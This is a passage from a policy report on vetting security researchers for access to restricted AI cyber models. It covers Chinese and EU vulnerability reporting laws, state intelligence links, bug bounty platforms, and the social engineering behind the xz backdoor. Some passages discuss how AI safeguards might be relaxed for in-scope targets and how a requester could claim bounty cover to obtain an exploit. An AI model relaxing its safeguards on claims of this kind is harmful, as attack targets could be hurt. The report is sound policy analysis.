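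A supplier that fails to fix or report a flaw risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, according to the law firm Garrigues. The best-known penalty came in December 2021, when MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats. In November, an engineer at the company had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to record events. Alibaba privately told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, as coordinated disclosure recommends. MIIT learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later.

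Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so Cary and Del Rosso think the case shows that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code. The suspension probably did Alibaba little harm, but it was a warning to other Chinese firms that telling the maintainer was not enough.

### How reports can reach the Ministry of State Security

The regulations require MIIT to share what it receives with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national CERT. CNCERT/CC runs an older vulnerability database and shares its contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use the information to protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found three worrying names among these partners: the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service; Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American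 insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies how to carry out and resist advanced attacks.

Published rules and membership lists document each step of this route, but they do not show that any particular report passed through it and was weaponized. MIIT's database is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. The researchers could not establish who may read which reports, and they infer offensive use from indirect evidence.

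Some of that evidence comes from a different database, which the MSS runs. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the MSS had delayed publishing severe flaws, probably so that its hackers could use them first. Publication also fell sharply in CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power stations, from a few hundred a year between 2018 and 2020 to only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT was not passing reports on to the manufacturers. One foreign manufacturer was sending MIIT reports of flaws it found in its own products but receiving no reports of flaws that others had found in them.

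The fall in publications could partly have a more innocent cause, because the new rules discourage publishing before a patch exists. One manufacturer's experience is weak evidence about a whole system. Cary and Del Rosso also accept that the MIIT database could improve China's defences. If Chinese security firms can read the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before the patch is ready.

From the membership requirements of the MSS database, they calculate that its 151 partner companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. These are the minimums the requirements imply, not counts of flaws delivered. Companies apply to join this scheme, which is separate from the 2021 reporting duty. The judgement that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws for use in attacks is also an inference, though a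 reasonable one about an intelligence service that asks for them. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, stated as fact in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese government.

Even the documented part would worry a researcher who wanted CNCERT/CC to vouch for them, because even honest staff might have to send what they learned to an intelligence office.

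### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, covers "products with digital elements", which include both software and devices such as routers. Article 14 obliges manufacturers to report a vulnerability once they know that attackers are exploiting it. Suppose a German router maker learns at nine on a Monday morning that criminals are using a flaw in its product:

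1. By nine on Tuesday, it must send an early warning listing the EU countries where it knows the router is available.
2. By nine on Thursday, it must describe in general terms the flaw, the exploit and anything users can do to protect themselves.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it must send a final report on the flaw's severity, the remedy and, if known, the attacker.

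The Act also covers severe incidents, such as an intruder slipping malicious code into the router's updates. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

The manufacturer files everything on a single platform that ENISA runs. The notice goes to ENISA and to the coordinating CSIRT in the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security, in this case Germany. That CSIRT forwards it to the coordinators in every other member state where the router is on sale. For a popular product, up to 27 national teams could learn of a flaw that has no fix.

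The reporting duties began as planned on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). ENISA switched on the platform the same day, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). In the first version, companies must type each notice into a web form, and one that picks the wrong country's CSIRT may have to start again. The Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, but the platform will not accept voluntary reports until a later phase. There is little evidence yet of whether the system gets flaws fixed sooner or keeps reports confidential, and ENISA's first required report on trends is not due until September 2028.

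The CSIRT that first receives a notice may delay forwarding it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) permits this if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and restrictions on how recipients handle the notice would not be enough. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other effective remedy within 72 hours.
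- The notice contains enough information to build an exploit.
- The CSIRT can share a partial version that still lets the other teams protect their countries.
- The CSIRT is already handling the flaw in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to share it.

A CSIRT may also withhold a notice from a particular team if that team has been hacked or seems unable to keep information confidential. The examples of inability, serious shortages of resources and outdated or vulnerable software, all concern carelessness. A team that kept its files secure but showed them to its own country's intelligence service would not clearly meet the condition for withholding.

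ENISA normally sees everything manufacturers report immediately. In rare cases, the manufacturer can limit how much of the 72-hour notice ENISA sees, for example because sharing it would harm the essential interests of the member state that received it. This exception protects a government's secrets from other governments, but it does not protect researchers from their own government.

### The objection to a store of unpatched flaws

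In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab asked the EU to reconsider its vulnerability disclosure requirements. They objected in *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (R Street Institute, 2023) that dozens of agencies would hold a real-time database of software with unfixed flaws. EFF, a digital rights group that joined them, warned that governments might keep the reported flaws to use in attacks.

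The signatories worried that agencies would use the database for surveillance, and that criminals or foreign spies would steal from it. Even a notice without technical details could help a skilled attacker, because knowing that a flaw exists makes it easier to find. They also thought manufacturers might become less willing to hear from researchers if each report led to a round of government notices.

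Theft from a government store of software vulnerabilities had already done serious damage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Windows secret for years before warning Microsoft in early 2017. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit for the flaw. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England, where many computers still lacked Microsoft's patch.

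The signatories asked the EU to delete the duty or rewrite it to require reports only after a fix was public, exempt good-faith research, and explicitly ban using or sharing the flaws for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes. The final Act kept the 24-hour warning and still covers unfixed flaws. However, it states in a recital, a passage that guides how courts interpret the law, that manufacturers should not have to report flaws found through good-faith testing. It also lets CSIRTs delay sharing and requires strict need-to-know handling while no fix exists. These provisions address some of the signatories' objections, though the letter may not have prompted them. The reporting articles still contain no ban on intelligence or offensive use.

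### Exploited flaws and newly found flaws

The most important difference between the Chinese and European rules is what triggers a report.

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone discovers a flaw | An attacker exploits a flaw |
| Who must report | Companies, with some dispute over which | Manufacturers |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| First recipients | An industry ministry | A national CSIRT and ENISA |
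| A researcher's good-faith discovery | The company must report it once it knows | No duty unless attackers are also using the flaw |

When an attacker is already using a flaw, a warning can help other potential victims. But a newly found flaw may be known only to the researcher and the manufacturer. Reporting it to a government increases the number of people who could misuse it, usually without telling defenders how to stop an attack.

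AI greatly widens the gap between what a reporting duty like the EU's covers and what one like China's covers. From 2023 to 2025, CISA added roughly 200 flaws a year to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities, far fewer than the 100,000 or more from Glasswing. A duty like the EU's would mostly cover flaws of the kind on CISA's list, while one like China's could cover nearly everything that AI finds in products whose makers do business in China.

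China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) could learn of an unpatched flaw without any Chinese researcher or intermediary being involved. Suppose an American with access to Mythos finds a flaw in an industrial controller and tells its German manufacturer, which also sells in China. On Cary and Del Rosso's reading of China's rules, the manufacturer must tell MIIT within two days, probably before it has a patch. They found several foreign companies on a list of firms that submit flaws in their own industrial products to MIIT. No method of vetting the American would prevent this. Anthropic or the researcher would have to consider the manufacturer's legal obligations before deciding when to send the details.

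### Intelligence links in the United States and Britain

Democratic governments also want access to unfixed flaws. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes another Atlantic Council report, which recommended that the United States strengthen its supply of exploits to remain competitive in cyberspace. But American law does not require companies to give the government every flaw they discover. Government agencies find flaws themselves or buy them, then decide whether to tell the manufacturer.

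The US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that obtains a flaw not publicly known submits it to an interagency board, which meets monthly. The members include the NSA and the CIA, but also departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger to people who rely on the software, and also consider the effects on business and foreign relations. If they decide to disclose it, the government should tell the manufacturer within seven working days where possible. If they decide to keep it secret, they reconsider every year.

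This gives defenders a formal voice, but outsiders can check very little of the process. The NSA provides the secretariat. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent the board from disclosing a flaw that the government bought. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process, but the number it kept remained classified. A board that meets monthly would also struggle with the number of flaws AI could find. If an agency's model found 1,000 serious flaws in a month, the members could not discuss each one carefully and would need a default rule for the rest.

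Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016 and includes the national CSIRT, is part of GCHQ, the agency responsible for electronic espionage. GCHQ's equities process, published in 2018, starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that considers difficult cases.

There are good reasons for the NCSC to be part of GCHQ. GCHQ's staff understand how skilled attackers work, and the NCSC can turn secret intelligence into warnings for British companies. The NCSC has also helped fix many flaws that GCHQ could have kept secret. But a researcher who asked the NCSC to sponsor them would have to trust a boundary inside GCHQ that they could not inspect. A foreign researcher would have even less reason to trust it, since GCHQ's job includes spying abroad.

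### What a state-linked sponsor could learn and do

A state-linked intermediary could learn something valuable without reading any exploits. It would probably ask researchers what they planned to do with the model, as Anthropic does. If five researchers at different firms all wanted help testing one brand of remote-access device, an intelligence service could reasonably guess that the device had weaknesses. The service would also have a list of the people most capable of finding them, which would be useful for recruitment or surveillance.

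A sponsor with the logs of researchers' AI use might learn of a confirmed flaw hours before the manufacturer does. Requiring researchers to notify their national CSIRT within 24 hours of confirming a flaw would raise the same problem. If the notice included technical details, the AI company would be imposing by contract much the same duty that China imposed by law.

A government could also require researchers to submit flaws in return for its recommendation for access to a restricted AI model. The MSS database is a precedent. Its top tier of partners must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. A similar requirement for AI access would give researchers a strong reason to send the government flaws that they would otherwise have reported only to the manufacturer.

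Governments have already controlled which researchers may take part in security work abroad. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, where they had been winning large prizes for finding flaws that the manufacturers then fixed. A government's order to a sponsor could be much harder to notice than that travel ban or the American order of June 2026. The sponsor might approve defence contractors in two days and leave a critic of the government waiting for months, and the critic could not tell this from an ordinary backlog.

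### Limiting the state's influence

One remedy is to keep vetting separate from vulnerability reports, so that the people who approve researchers never see what those researchers find. Moving the two jobs to different offices would help against casual curiosity, but not if the law required the offices to share information, as Chinese law requires MIIT to share with CNCERT/CC. A separate legal body with its own staff and records would be safer, particularly if the national CSIRT could not demand its files.

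Separation conflicts with one of the most promising uses of a CSIRT, attesting to a researcher's record of disclosure, because the CSIRT can do that only if it has the reports. It could reduce the risk by counting only flaws that manufacturers have already fixed and giving the vetting body a total without product names.

The same approach could limit the data used in the rest of the process. The intermediary could give the researcher a digitally signed statement confirming their identity and disclosure record. The researcher would pass this to the AI company, so the intermediary would not need to know which model the researcher wanted or why. The researcher could also send the CSIRT a cryptographic hash of the report, which reveals nothing about its contents, to show later that they had reported a flaw promptly. The CSIRT could not tell the hash of a real report from that of nonsense, so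 the manufacturer would eventually have to confirm receiving the report.

A body that only attests to facts about researchers can work with minimal data much more easily than one that sponsors them. To supervise researchers, a sponsor has to know what they are doing, and a government that had to pay for misuse would have a good argument for seeing more data. State-linked bodies should therefore attest to facts and leave supervision to someone else. The AI company would still hold the prompts, and an American court could order it to hand them over.

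A legal ban on using researchers' information for intelligence or attacks would go further than an internal policy. Critics of the Cyber Resilience Act asked for such a ban. In the United States, CISA's model disclosure policy for federal agencies contains a voluntary version, a promise to use researchers' reports "for defensive purposes only". A statute could extend that promise to vetting records and attach criminal penalties. But violations would be hard to detect, because an intelligence service rarely reveals how it learned of a flaw. The ban would need an independent inspector with access to secret files, and it could not include an exemption for national security. Governments that already respect limits on their agencies are the most likely to accept those terms.

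Researchers could also choose among several intermediaries. A Polish researcher who distrusted their government might go to a university, a foundation or a CSIRT in another country. This would make it harder for one government to exclude people, but it would also let attackers look for a careless sponsor.

The alternatives must also be independent of one another. Several kinds of organisation in China collect vulnerabilities, including a commercial bounty marketplace called Vulbox, a university and a security company. All three supply CNCERT/CC's database, so a researcher who uses one of them to avoid the national CERT may still end up sending it the flaw. A foreign intermediary would be a real alternative, but it would usually know the researcher less well. A Chinese researcher whose work it supervised would break Article 9 by showing it an unpublished flaw in any product other than the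 intermediary's own.

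## Bug bounty platforms and their vetting of researchers

Commercial bug bounty platforms work with independent researchers daily and record how often each one's reports are correct. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two large American platforms, let almost anyone sign up, then offer the most reliable researchers better-paid work. Synack, also American, tests people before admitting them and monitors their work on clients' systems. All three could tell an AI company a good deal about a researcher with no employer. But they also have ties to governments. HackerOne (2026) lists the US Department of Defense and the British Ministry of Defence among its customers.

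### How HackerOne scores researchers

HackerOne's *Reputation*, a guide for researchers, describes a points system in which new profiles start with 100 points. A researcher gains 7 points for a report that the client accepts as valid, loses 5 for one that the client closes as not applicable, and loses 10 for spam. A bounty adds another 10 to 50, depending on how it compares with what that client usually pays.

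HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines two averages based on these points. Signal is the average points per report (−10 to 7) and measures how often a researcher is right. Impact is the average points per bounty (0 to 50) and measures how serious the flaws are.

A researcher whose reports are all either valid or not applicable needs at least three valid ones for every inapplicable one to reach a signal of 4. But signal leaves out duplicates, reports the researcher withdrew, and "informative" reports, which clients don't need to act on, so someone with 9 valid reports, 3 inapplicable ones and 88 informative ones would also have a signal of 4. Impact can mislead too, because it depends on what each client normally pays. A $500 bounty from a client that normally pays $200 can earn more points than a $2,000 bounty from one that normally pays $3,000.

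Clients can set a minimum for a researcher's signal, which HackerOne calculates over the past year. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* gives 0 as the usual threshold and warns that only a minority of active researchers exceed 3. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, requires a signal of 1. Researchers below a client's threshold get three trial reports, and if none succeeds, they must wait 90 days for more.

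Researchers with better scores receive invitations to private programmes, which they cannot otherwise join. HackerOne looks for an established reputation, a signal of at least 0 and no violations of its code of conduct. Bugcrowd requires that at least half of a researcher's submissions in the past 90 days were valid. GitHub (2026), which runs its own bounty programme, has created a permanent invitation-only tier with higher payments for its best researchers. According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, the company also checks daily whether each programme has received enough reports. HackerOne may therefore invite a researcher partly because a client needs more testers.

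These records are good evidence that an account's owner finds real flaws and describes them accurately, but they don't cover what that person does off the platform. They are also becoming weaker evidence of personal skill. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes how an automated tool from the company XBOW topped HackerOne's US leaderboard after reporting 285 vulnerabilities. A criminal with a similar tool could build a respectable record much faster than by hand.

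### Identity checks and the Clear tier

In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne began requiring researchers to prove their identity before submitting reports to its paid programmes, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by the company's vice-president of operations. Previously, the company had to check their identity only before paying them. Programmes that do not pay for reports remain open to everyone.

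According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, researchers must be at least 18 to complete its identity check, although younger ones can ask about alternatives. Every year, they must photograph a physical passport or other identity document for Veriff, an outside verification company, and may have to take a selfie. Each person may verify only one profile, and anyone who forges a document or has somebody else complete the check faces a permanent ban.

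Bugcrowd has a similar rule for most of its managed bounties. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* says the rule is meant to reduce poor reports from new or "rotating" accounts. According to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, HackerOne gave similar reasons and also wanted researchers' reputations to stay attached to verified identities. Neither explanation mentions the misuse of AI.

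An identity check makes it likely that a real adult with a genuine document owns the account, and it makes a ban harder to evade. It doesn't show whether that adult is honest or who uses the account later. It also depends on which documents the vendor accepts. HackerOne uses Veriff and makes no exceptions for researchers whose passports Veriff doesn't support.

HackerOne Clear is a stricter tier for clients with sensitive systems. Candidates need at least a lifetime signal of 4, an impact of 15 and $15,000 in bounties, according to HackerOne's *Background Checks*. They then need to pass a criminal background check covering the past seven years, which HackerOne repeats regularly. HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement* also provides for checks of government sanctions lists and professional references. Some clients also want proof of residency or citizenship.

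The background check shows only that the vendor found no disqualifying record, and many computer crimes never lead to a conviction. HackerOne orders the fullest check that local law allows, so the same blue badge can represent a thorough search in one country and a limited one in another. Researchers cannot join Clear in places where the law forbids such checks. HackerOne's list of these places includes Israel, Hong Kong, Kosovo and Sierra Leone. An AI company that required Clear membership would exclude everyone in Israel, which has one of the world's strongest security industries, for reasons unrelated to trust.

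### The Synack Red Team and its gateway

Synack does most of its vetting before a researcher sees a client's system. Applicants to the Synack Red Team submit a résumé, take a practical hacking test, have an interview, pass identity and background checks, and complete training. According to Synack's *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*, the company has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and the team has more than 1,500 members. HackerOne's guides to Clear give no comparable figures.

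Synack's low acceptance rate may partly reflect client demand, because Synack keeps a waiting list to match the team's skills and locations to what clients need. A trustworthy applicant may wait because there is little work in their region. Certain professional certificates let applicants skip the résumé review, the waiting list or the practical test. A recommendation from one of the team's official mentors can replace the résumé review, while an ordinary member's recommendation only gives the applicant priority. Neither kind of recommendation replaces the background check. Synack uses personal vouching as FIRST does, but gives it less weight.

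| | HackerOne, identity-verified | HackerOne Clear | Synack Red Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Adults with a supported document | Invitation based on past results | Application and selection |
| Evidence of skill | None required | Signal, impact and bounty minimums | Practical test or accepted certificates |
| Criminal record check | No | Yes, where legal | Yes |
| Monitoring of tests | Only if the programme requires it | Only if the programme requires it | All testing |

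Once researchers are admitted, Synack monitors them much more closely than HackerOne usually does. They work in virtual desktops that Synack owns and connect to clients through a private network called LaunchPoint. Synack's data sheet describes "full packet capture" (Synack, 2023), meaning the company records all the network traffic from a test. A client can pause the test at any time, and Synack then shuts down the supporting machines within seconds. HackerOne also has a gateway, but its *Vetted Cybersecurity Partners* describes the gateway as a restriction that applies when a programme explicitly requires it.

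The recording shows which systems a researcher contacted and when, but not what the researcher does on a personal laptop, including any questions they ask an AI model there.

Synack could close some of that gap by running a restricted model inside its own workspaces. The AI company would see the prompts and Synack would see the network traffic, so they could check whether a researcher used an exploit only on the system the client had agreed to have tested. Synack could also stop the test without waiting for the AI company to finish investigating. A dishonest researcher could still photograph the screen and rebuild the exploit at home, but that would be slower and riskier than copying a file.

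Anthropic's current rules leave little room for Synack to sponsor its researchers. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, about 5% of Synack's team. Synack's researchers are independent contractors, so Anthropic would have to accept contractors as members of the applicant's team. Synack would also have to take on a new kind of liability. It now agrees to protect researchers against certain legal claims if a client misstates the scope of a test, but as a sponsor it would have to pay when the researcher was at fault.

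### AI models on the platforms

As a Daybreak partner, HackerOne has offered OpenAI's cyber models since September 2026 in three products that audit code or help fix flaws. Customers choose whether to switch the models on. HackerOne's announcement describes its researchers as a separate, complementary layer of security and does not mention giving researchers access to the models or passing researchers' verification results to OpenAI.

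HackerOne also works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, an initiative OpenAI built with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. HackerOne's *Patch the Planet* describes the platform's contribution as the shared system for receiving, checking and tracking reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. This gives HackerOne experience of handling AI-assisted research by known partners, but not of deciding who should get access to the AI.

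YesWeHack, a French platform, gives ordinary bounty hunters an AI tool. *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code* (pwnii, 2026) introduces the tool, a free, open-source add-on for Anthropic's coding assistant. It helps hunters organise their evidence and notice what is missing from a report. It does not look for bugs or relax the model's safeguards.

Sharing a researcher's verification status with an AI company would be technically easy. A HackerOne profile already displays a green badge for a verified identity and a blue one for Clear. The AI company would only need to confirm that the applicant controls the profile, for example by asking HackerOne to send a signed statement with the researcher's permission. Permission matters because many researchers work under aliases. Synack promises not to reveal members' identities without consent unless the law or an investigation into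 possible rule-breaking requires it.

### The employee who resubmitted researchers' reports

All these checks apply to researchers, but a platform's own staff may see far more unfixed flaws than any researcher does. In 2022 a HackerOne employee used that access to steal from the researchers who had found the flaws.

The employee's job was triage, checking new reports and deciding how urgent they were. The Hacker News (2022) reported that the employee had access to HackerOne's systems from 4 April to 23 June. During that time the employee copied confidential reports and reported the same flaws to customers outside the platform, hoping to collect bounties for other people's discoveries. According to TechTarget, the employee used the alias "rzlr" and contacted seven customers.

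A customer exposed the scheme on 22 June by telling HackerOne that it had received a suspicious report of a flaw it already knew about. The Stack reported that the customer doubted that two researchers had found the bug independently, although this often happens. Within a day HackerOne had identified the employee and cut off their access. Makologics adds that HackerOne remotely locked the employee's laptop and followed payments to link them to a false researcher account. HackerOne dismissed the employee on 30 June.

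HackerOne later promised more detailed logging, tighter separation of data to limit what one person could take, and better detection of unusual access by staff. It believed nobody had used the stolen vulnerability information in an attack.

The response was fast, but it began only because the thief contacted people who already had the reports. An employee who sold the flaws to a criminal instead would not have produced suspicious duplicates, and might have left no payments on the platform to trace. A platform that sponsored AI users would hold even more tempting material if it also received their prompts. It would need to record its staff's access as carefully as Synack records its researchers' tests, and someone outside the triage team would have to read those records.

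### Frozen payments in 2022

HackerOne had already lost the trust of some researchers that spring, when it stopped paying researchers in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine. One Belarusian said the company was holding $25,000 in bounties. Marten Mickos, then its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company would redirect such rewards to UNICEF, but later clarified that it would donate the money only if the researcher asked.

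Some Ukrainians also found their payments blocked. HackerOne's support staff had told them it was pausing transactions with Ukraine as well as with Russia and Belarus, a message for which the company apologised. It had to screen payments to Ukraine because American sanctions covered the occupied regions, but that did not justify treating the whole country as sanctioned.

HackerOne also suspended the bounty programme of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, so researchers everywhere lost that route for reporting flaws in its antivirus software. Russian companies launched their own bounty platforms later that year.

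Like FIRST's suspension of Russian teams, the exclusions were unrelated to anyone's conduct. They could be harsher for an individual, who lost both income and the use of a record built over years. If the same platform had sponsored the researcher's AI access, they would presumably have lost that too. Signed records that researchers could keep would have reduced the damage, because a Belarusian with 200 valid reports could have proved that history to another platform instead of starting again as a beginner.

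Citizenship checks in Clear would let a platform immediately identify the researchers affected by an order like the American one of June 2026, which would make it easier to exclude them.

### AI-generated reports and the end of curl's bounty

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data for a huge number of apps and devices, were among the first to complain loudly. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project would instantly ban anyone who submitted what it considered AI slop through HackerOne. He compared the flood of these reports to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a system by overwhelming it with traffic. The project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI's help.

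By the autumn, researchers using AI tools had reported dozens of real bugs to curl's developers. Useless reports kept coming as well, and fewer than 5% of the year's submissions were vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Curl ended its bounty programme on 31 January 2026, having paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The project still wanted reports, but Stenberg hoped that removing the money would discourage people from sending guesses.

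Lee's description of January 2026 as the end of HackerOne's "human-only" era is hard to reconcile with curl's experience. February probably marked a change in scale. Reports to HackerOne more than doubled after new AI models and tools came out that month, and in the third quarter the platform received 130% more reports than a year earlier. Open-source projects had even higher submission rates, partly because several researchers were running the same AI scanners on the same public code.

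HackerOne responded with the identity checks, more staff and AI agents that automatically close obvious spam and duplicates. The agents now handle nearly half of all reports. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, and a person reviews the case if the researcher comments on the closed report. In October the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

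A platform that can process this many reports has some of the administrative capacity a sponsor needs, but to supervise AI use it would also need people to investigate ambiguous behaviour.

The agents could also make mistakes, which would matter more once a researcher's score affects their AI access. At present, if an agent wrongly closes a valid report as spam, the researcher loses 10 points and perhaps a bounty. If an AI company withdrew access from anyone whose signal fell below a threshold, the researcher could also lose the tool they worked with. The platform would need to correct the record before the AI company acted on it.

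### Whom the platforms work for

Bug bounty platforms get their money from the companies whose systems researchers test. AWS lists a one-year HackerOne contract at $500,000, with extra charges for rewards beyond the agreed amount. Fortune (2014) reported that Synack charged a flat subscription regardless of what its researchers found. Both platforms therefore have a strong reason to remove anyone who harms a client. They have much less to lose if a researcher uses an AI model to attack a hospital that isn't a client, so a sponsorship agreement would have to add a penalty for harm to non-clients.

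Platforms used to benefit from having more researchers and more reports, since clients were paying for the attention of a large crowd. Receiving so many poor reports has weakened their incentive to grow this way. An AI company could easily restore that incentive by paying a platform for each researcher the platform approved. A fixed fee would be safer, and Synack has shown that a platform can operate on one.

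Synack does not run public programmes that pay bounties. It says such programmes could encourage or cover for unethical hacking, presumably because someone caught breaking into a system could claim to have been looking for a bounty. If AI access were restricted, a person who asked a model for an attack on a bank could use the same excuse by pointing to the bank's public programme, whether or not they intended to report what they found.

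Platforms also sell AI testing that competes with their researchers. HackerOne's OpenAI-powered code audit looks for some of the same flaws as its bounty hunters do, and Synack sells AI agents alongside human testers. If HackerOne decided which researchers could use OpenAI's best model, it would be choosing who could compete with its own products on equal terms. It might not reject any researchers outright, but it would have little commercial reason to approve them quickly.

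Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, argues that AI makes a crowd of human researchers more valuable because people bring different ideas to the same system, while models trained on similar data may not. Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, reports that payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Sprague also expects routine findings to earn less. In HackerOne's own survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. These researchers are the most likely to want a model that can write exploits.

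HackerOne may not want to argue with AI companies over a rejected researcher, because it sells them security testing, buys their models and resells their technology. Anthropic, for example, is a HackerOne customer, and Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* describes HackerOne's use of Claude in its triage assistant.

Researchers have already argued with HackerOne over who benefits from their work. In early 2026 the company advertised AI agents that drew on years of testing real systems, and bounty hunters asked whether it had used their reports to train software that might replace them. Sprague denied it. In announcing the OpenAI partnership, HackerOne repeated that nobody may use confidential submissions or customers' vulnerability data to train or improve generative AI models.

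That promise does not cover public reports, and it does not stop HackerOne from learning from submissions in other ways. Lee says the company uses researchers' past results to prioritize reports and its analysts' feedback to make its agents more accurate. This can be consistent with the promise if the feedback changes the agents' instructions and not the underlying model. Researchers might still feel that the company had taken something from them if their reports helped teach an agent to spot similar bugs.

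### The case for platforms

Bug bounty platforms can assess a talented stranger better than universities or national CSIRTs can. A self-taught 20-year-old in Indonesia can join HackerOne without a degree, an employer or a government contact. A few valid reports bring invitations, and a few years of valid reports could satisfy the conditions for Clear. At each stage the evidence comes from clients who checked the flaws on their own systems and usually had to pay for them, which makes it much harder to fake than a reference letter. Platforms can also assess people whom OpenAI and Anthropic largely exclude from exploit work because no organisation backs them.

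Platforms can also punish researchers who break the rules. On HackerOne, they can lose their invitations and future income, and the one-profile rule makes it difficult to return under another name. Clear members have the most to lose. But the prospect of a ban will deter a researcher who needs to cheat only once much less than one who wants a long career. Exploit brokers have publicly offered more than $1 million for a single way of breaking into a phone, far more than the $15,000 in bounties that Clear requires.

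The platforms' most unusual advantage is knowing what a researcher has permission to attack. Each bounty programme publishes a scope, a list of the systems researchers may test and the methods they may use. An AI company that receives a request to break into a bank's website usually cannot reliably find out whether the bank agreed. HackerOne could confirm that the researcher had joined the bank's programme and that the website was in scope. The AI company could then relax its safeguards for that target while refusing the same request about another bank.

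This would work best for flaws specific to one website, such as a refund process that pays out twice. An exploit for a component that thousands of companies use would also work outside the programme, so one client's permission gives an AI company little assurance about where the researcher will use it next. For such exploits, the platform would have to run the model in workspaces like Synack's, or keep the exploit and give the researcher only the result.

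## Open-source foundations and the xz backdoor

Open-source foundations know many of the people who write and repair open-source software, while bug bounty platforms mostly know people who look for flaws in other people's software. Open-source maintainers need good security tools, but they are also well placed to attack their own users because they decide what goes into each new version. In 2024, somebody who had spent more than two years helping with a small compression program called xz attacked its users by adding a backdoor to it.

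### What foundations do

A foundation is a legal entity that can accept donations, own trademarks, sign contracts and pay for servers on a software project's behalf. The Apache Software Foundation does this for about 300 projects, including Log4j, and the volunteers on these projects all work under the same basic rules. The Python Software Foundation supports the Python programming language and runs PyPI, the index from which programmers download Python packages.

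The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit trade association whose members are mostly companies, hosts many projects besides Linux. Its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) writes security guidance and trains developers, and a fund called Alpha-Omega pays for security work at important projects and other foundations.

Most open-source software doesn't belong to a foundation. PyPI holds hundreds of thousands of Python packages, and npm holds millions for JavaScript. Almost anyone can upload one, so the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, distributes the work of many people it knows nothing about. Even widely used projects can be outside a foundation, as curl is and xz was. If foundations vouched only for their own projects' developers, they would miss many of the volunteers who have the least help.

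### How "Jia Tan" took over xz

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format, with help from others, between 2005 and 2008. Linux systems came to use it to compress software packages and even the kernel, but for Collin it remained "an unpaid hobby project". Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct how Collin lost control of the project.

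Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch on 29 October 2021. More followed, which also seem harmless in retrospect, and Collin had accepted four patches by April 2022.

Then other people began to complain. "Jigar Kumar" objected that one of Tan's patches was taking too long, and "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand part of the project to somebody else. On 29 June, Collin told them that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

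The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

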